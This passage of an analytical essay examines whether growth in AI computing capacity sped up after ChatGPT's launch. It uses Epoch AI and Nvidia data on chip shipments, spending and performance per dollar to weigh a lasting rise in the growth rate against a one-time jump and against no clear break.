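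A line of the same kind, fitted to the fourteen quarters for which Nvidia's figures are complete (the second quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025), gives growth of about 3.9× a year for all designers combined and 3.3× for Nvidia alone. Nvidia's share barely changed once all the designers were in the data, so the gap arose earlier, as the others were added. Incomplete coverage explains the whole gap if Nvidia's true share in 2022 was about 62%, its share for early 2024 in the same table, and about half the gap if its true share was three-quarters.

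The published 3.3× is lower than 3.9×, probably because the fit includes the partial quarters at both ends of the table. Adding those quarters lowers 3.9× to 3.4×. The last quarter lacks most of Nvidia's and Google's sales, which lowers the estimate by about as much as the growing coverage raises it. These errors happen to roughly cancel, which is partly why 3.3× is a reasonable figure for Nvidia.

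The choice of years matters more than either flaw. Nvidia's additions were nearly flat until early 2023, rose 4.9× in the next three quarters, and have grown about 2.6× a year since. A single trend line through all three periods gives growth of 3.3× a year, which doesn't match the rate in any of them.

### More chips, faster chips and bigger budgets

The computing capacity added by Nvidia chips grew in 2023 partly because more chips shipped and partly because the chips were faster. How much each contributed depends on which periods one compares.

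| Nvidia's additions | Growth | From more chips | From faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 against 2022 | 3.8× | 1.5× | 2.4× |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 against fourth quarter of 2022 | 5.8× | 2.7× | 2.2× |

Faster chips accounted for most of the growth in the yearly totals. In the fourth-quarter comparison, the increase in the number of chips contributed slightly more than faster chips did, because shipments were unusually low at the end of 2022. Nvidia shipped about 226,000 flagship GPUs in the second quarter of that year and only 174,000 in the fourth, as some of its revenue moved to the more expensive H100.

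Neither split measures the H100's contribution well, because customers paid more for the extra speed. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 at peak but cost about 2.5 times as much, so Epoch AI calculates that in early 2023 the same budget bought only 27% more performance in H100s than in A100s.

A more useful split is between spending and performance per dollar. At $12,000 for an A100 or A800 and $30,000 for an H100 or H800, customers spent about $2.7 billion on Nvidia's flagship chips in the last quarter of 2022 and $13.6 billion in the last quarter of 2023, or 5.1 times as much. Performance per dollar improved by a factor of only 1.15, since some customers had already switched to the newer chips by the end of 2022. Multiplied together, the two factors give the 5.8× growth, and spending accounts for more than nine-tenths of it on a logarithmic scale.

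Across all designers, customers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, 1.6 times the $120 billion they spent in 2024 (both in constant 2025 dollars), while performance per dollar improved by 91%. Epoch AI measures performance by multiplying each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles, which credits the B300 with its fast 4-bit mode and so somewhat overstates the improvement in 2025. Even so, better chips accounted for most of the growth in 2025, after contributing almost nothing to growth in 2023.

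### ChatGPT or the H100

Customers may have spent five times as much because ChatGPT made them want AI hardware, or because the H100 was the first chip they thought worth buying on that scale. ChatGPT and the H100 launched at nearly the same time, so nobody can separate the two causes completely, but a few comparisons help distinguish them.

By the first quarter of 2023, the H100 already accounted for more than half of spending on Nvidia's flagship chips. Yet total spending on those chips was only about 8% higher than in the third quarter of 2022, when the H100 had barely begun to ship. At first, then, customers switched to the new chip without spending much more. Spending jumped in the quarter that began in May 2023, well after both the H100 and ChatGPT had launched. This evidence is limited because H100s were scarce at first, and buyers who wanted more of them may have had to wait. Epoch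 AI's split of sales between A100s and H100s in those months also involves a good deal of judgment.

Google had no chip like the H100 in 2023, but it still sharply increased its purchases. Epoch AI's estimates for November and December 2022, scaled up to a full quarter, imply that Google's spending on TPUs rose 2.4×, from about $470 million at the end of 2022 to $1.1 billion at the end of 2023. The number of TPUs grew 2.6×, almost the same as the number of Nvidia's GPUs, but Google's spending grew much less than that of Nvidia's customers. Google is only one buyer, and the estimates for 2022 are rough.

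Nvidia's compute revenue grew about 2.3× in the year the V100 arrived in volume, 1.7× in the year of the A100, and 1.6× in Blackwell's first full year. In the H100's first full year it grew 3.4×. If the H100's launch would have produced growth of 1.6× to 2.3× in ordinary times, something else multiplied revenue by a further 1.5 to 2.1. The obvious candidate is new demand for AI after ChatGPT. This calculation treats the two causes as independent, but they probably were not, because companies that wanted to train large language models after ChatGPT wanted the fastest chip, and the H100's arrival let them buy it.

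### The case for a lasting rise in rate

The simplest argument that growth sped up is weak because it compares two estimates that measure different things over different years. Epoch AI estimates that additions to computing capacity have grown 3.3× a year since 2022 (90% interval 2.7× to 4.1×) and that the installed stock has grown 2.3× a year since 2019 (2.2× to 2.5×), so it means little that the intervals don't overlap.

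Spending is much better evidence that growth sped up. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew an average of 1.62× a year before 2023. Between the quarter to January 2024, when the jump was mostly over, and the quarter to October 2026, it grew 1.9× a year. Growth has also been speeding up, whereas a temporary surge would be fading by now. NVIDIA (2025) reported annual growth of 66% for the quarter to October 2025, and NVIDIA (2026) reported 117% for the quarter to July 2026.

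Chips seem to have improved at about the same pace as before. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 of 2016, or growth of 1.5× a year, and that the average chip bought since 2023 has also improved by about 49% a year. If performance per dollar keeps growing 1.5× a year and compute revenue grows 1.9× a year instead of the earlier 1.55×, capacity additions should grow about 2.8× a year instead of 2.3×. The 16-bit comparison also points to faster growth.

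A market with more buyers would also be less likely to fall back to its old growth rate. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August 2026 that one AI lab had been driving the buildout a year earlier and that several labs were now expanding in parallel, though he had an interest in saying so. According to Epoch AI, hyperscalers have been raising their total capital spending by about 70% a year and plan similar growth for 2026.

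There are two serious objections to the claim that growth sped up. The old revenue series varied so much from year to year that the difference between 1.6× and 1.9× over less than three years could be due to chance. Revenue growth in 2026 also includes higher memory prices, more networking equipment and purchases that Nvidia helped to finance, so it overstates the growth in chips. Nvidia forecasts growth of about 75% for fiscal 2028, which would be much closer to the old average.

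Growth at the largest sites and labs is weaker evidence about total growth, because it partly reflects capacity becoming more concentrated. OpenAI's computing power, for example, grew about 4× in both 2024 and 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, so it could grow much faster than the total by taking a larger share.

### The case for a one-time rise in level

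The revenue series looks more like a single rise than a lasting increase in the growth rate. Revenue was flat through 2022, rose 141% in one quarter, and then grew more slowly almost every quarter until mid-2025. A footnote in Epoch AI's May 2026 newsletter describes Nvidia's AI sales as having "spiked discontinuously in 2023 before settling to a ~70% annual growth rate". That rate is close to the old average of 62%.

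On this reading, spending growth of 1.7× a year and chip improvement of 1.5× a year multiply to growth in additions of about 2.5×, which is what Juniewicz and You measured for the years since 2024. The same calculation for the years before 2023, when compute revenue grew 1.55× a year, gives about 2.3×. The same newsletter assumes that chips improve more slowly, by about 30% a year, which would lower both results but leave the gap just as small.

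The world's installed capacity tripled in 2025 but grew only 2.6× in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. This slowdown also fits a one-time rise in the level, after which the growth factor should fall towards 2.5×. If the growth rate had risen for good, the factor should have climbed towards a new, higher value or at least held steady.

The 2026 figures are the hardest to reconcile with a one-time jump. After such a jump, revenue should grow at its old rate, but in the two most recent quarters it more than doubled from a year earlier. If there was only one jump, the recent speed-up has to be another temporary surge or mostly a result of higher prices. Neither explanation is far-fetched, since Nvidia's data-center revenue also more than doubled in some years before ChatGPT and then slowed again. But a second jump so soon after the first would look a lot like a higher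 growth rate.

### The case for no clear break

The years around ChatGPT's release look less unusual over a longer period. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the most notable AI models has grown 4.1× a year since 2010. They describe the growth of leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 with a single rate of 2.5× a year. That matches the rate of additions since 2024.

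Growth is uneven within a chip generation, so a fair comparison should use the same point in each generation. The first full years of Nvidia's last four main generations were 2018 for the V100, 2021 for the A100, 2023 for the H100 and 2025 for Blackwell.

| Between first full years | Growth of additions a year, 16-bit | Growth of additions a year, 8-bit | Growth of compute revenue a year |
|---|---|---|---|
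| V100 to A100, 2018 to 2021 | 2.0× | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| A100 to H100, 2021 to 2023 | 2.4× | 2.4× | 2.2× |
| H100 to Blackwell, 2023 to 2025 | 2.9× | 2.9× | 2.0× |

Measured this way, additions in 2023 were roughly in line with earlier growth. Part of the surge made up for a slow 2022, when buyers may have been waiting for the H100. At 16-bit precision, the growth rate rises gradually from one chip generation to the next, with no sharp change when ChatGPT launched, and at 8-bit precision it doesn't change until after 2023.

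The revenue column counts against this reading, because spending growth clearly rose, from 1.4× a year to 2.2×. It then stayed near 2× for the next two years, although that figure is somewhat too high because the jump came in mid-2023 and raised the figures for both later periods. Additions look smooth only because changes in performance per dollar happened to offset the changes in spending. Performance per dollar improved quickly between the V100 and the A100, when budgets were growing slowly, and very little between the A100 and the H100, when budgets were growing fast. If the H100 had improved on the A100's value as much as Blackwell later improved on the H100's, the same spending would have made 2023 look like a very large break in computing power too.
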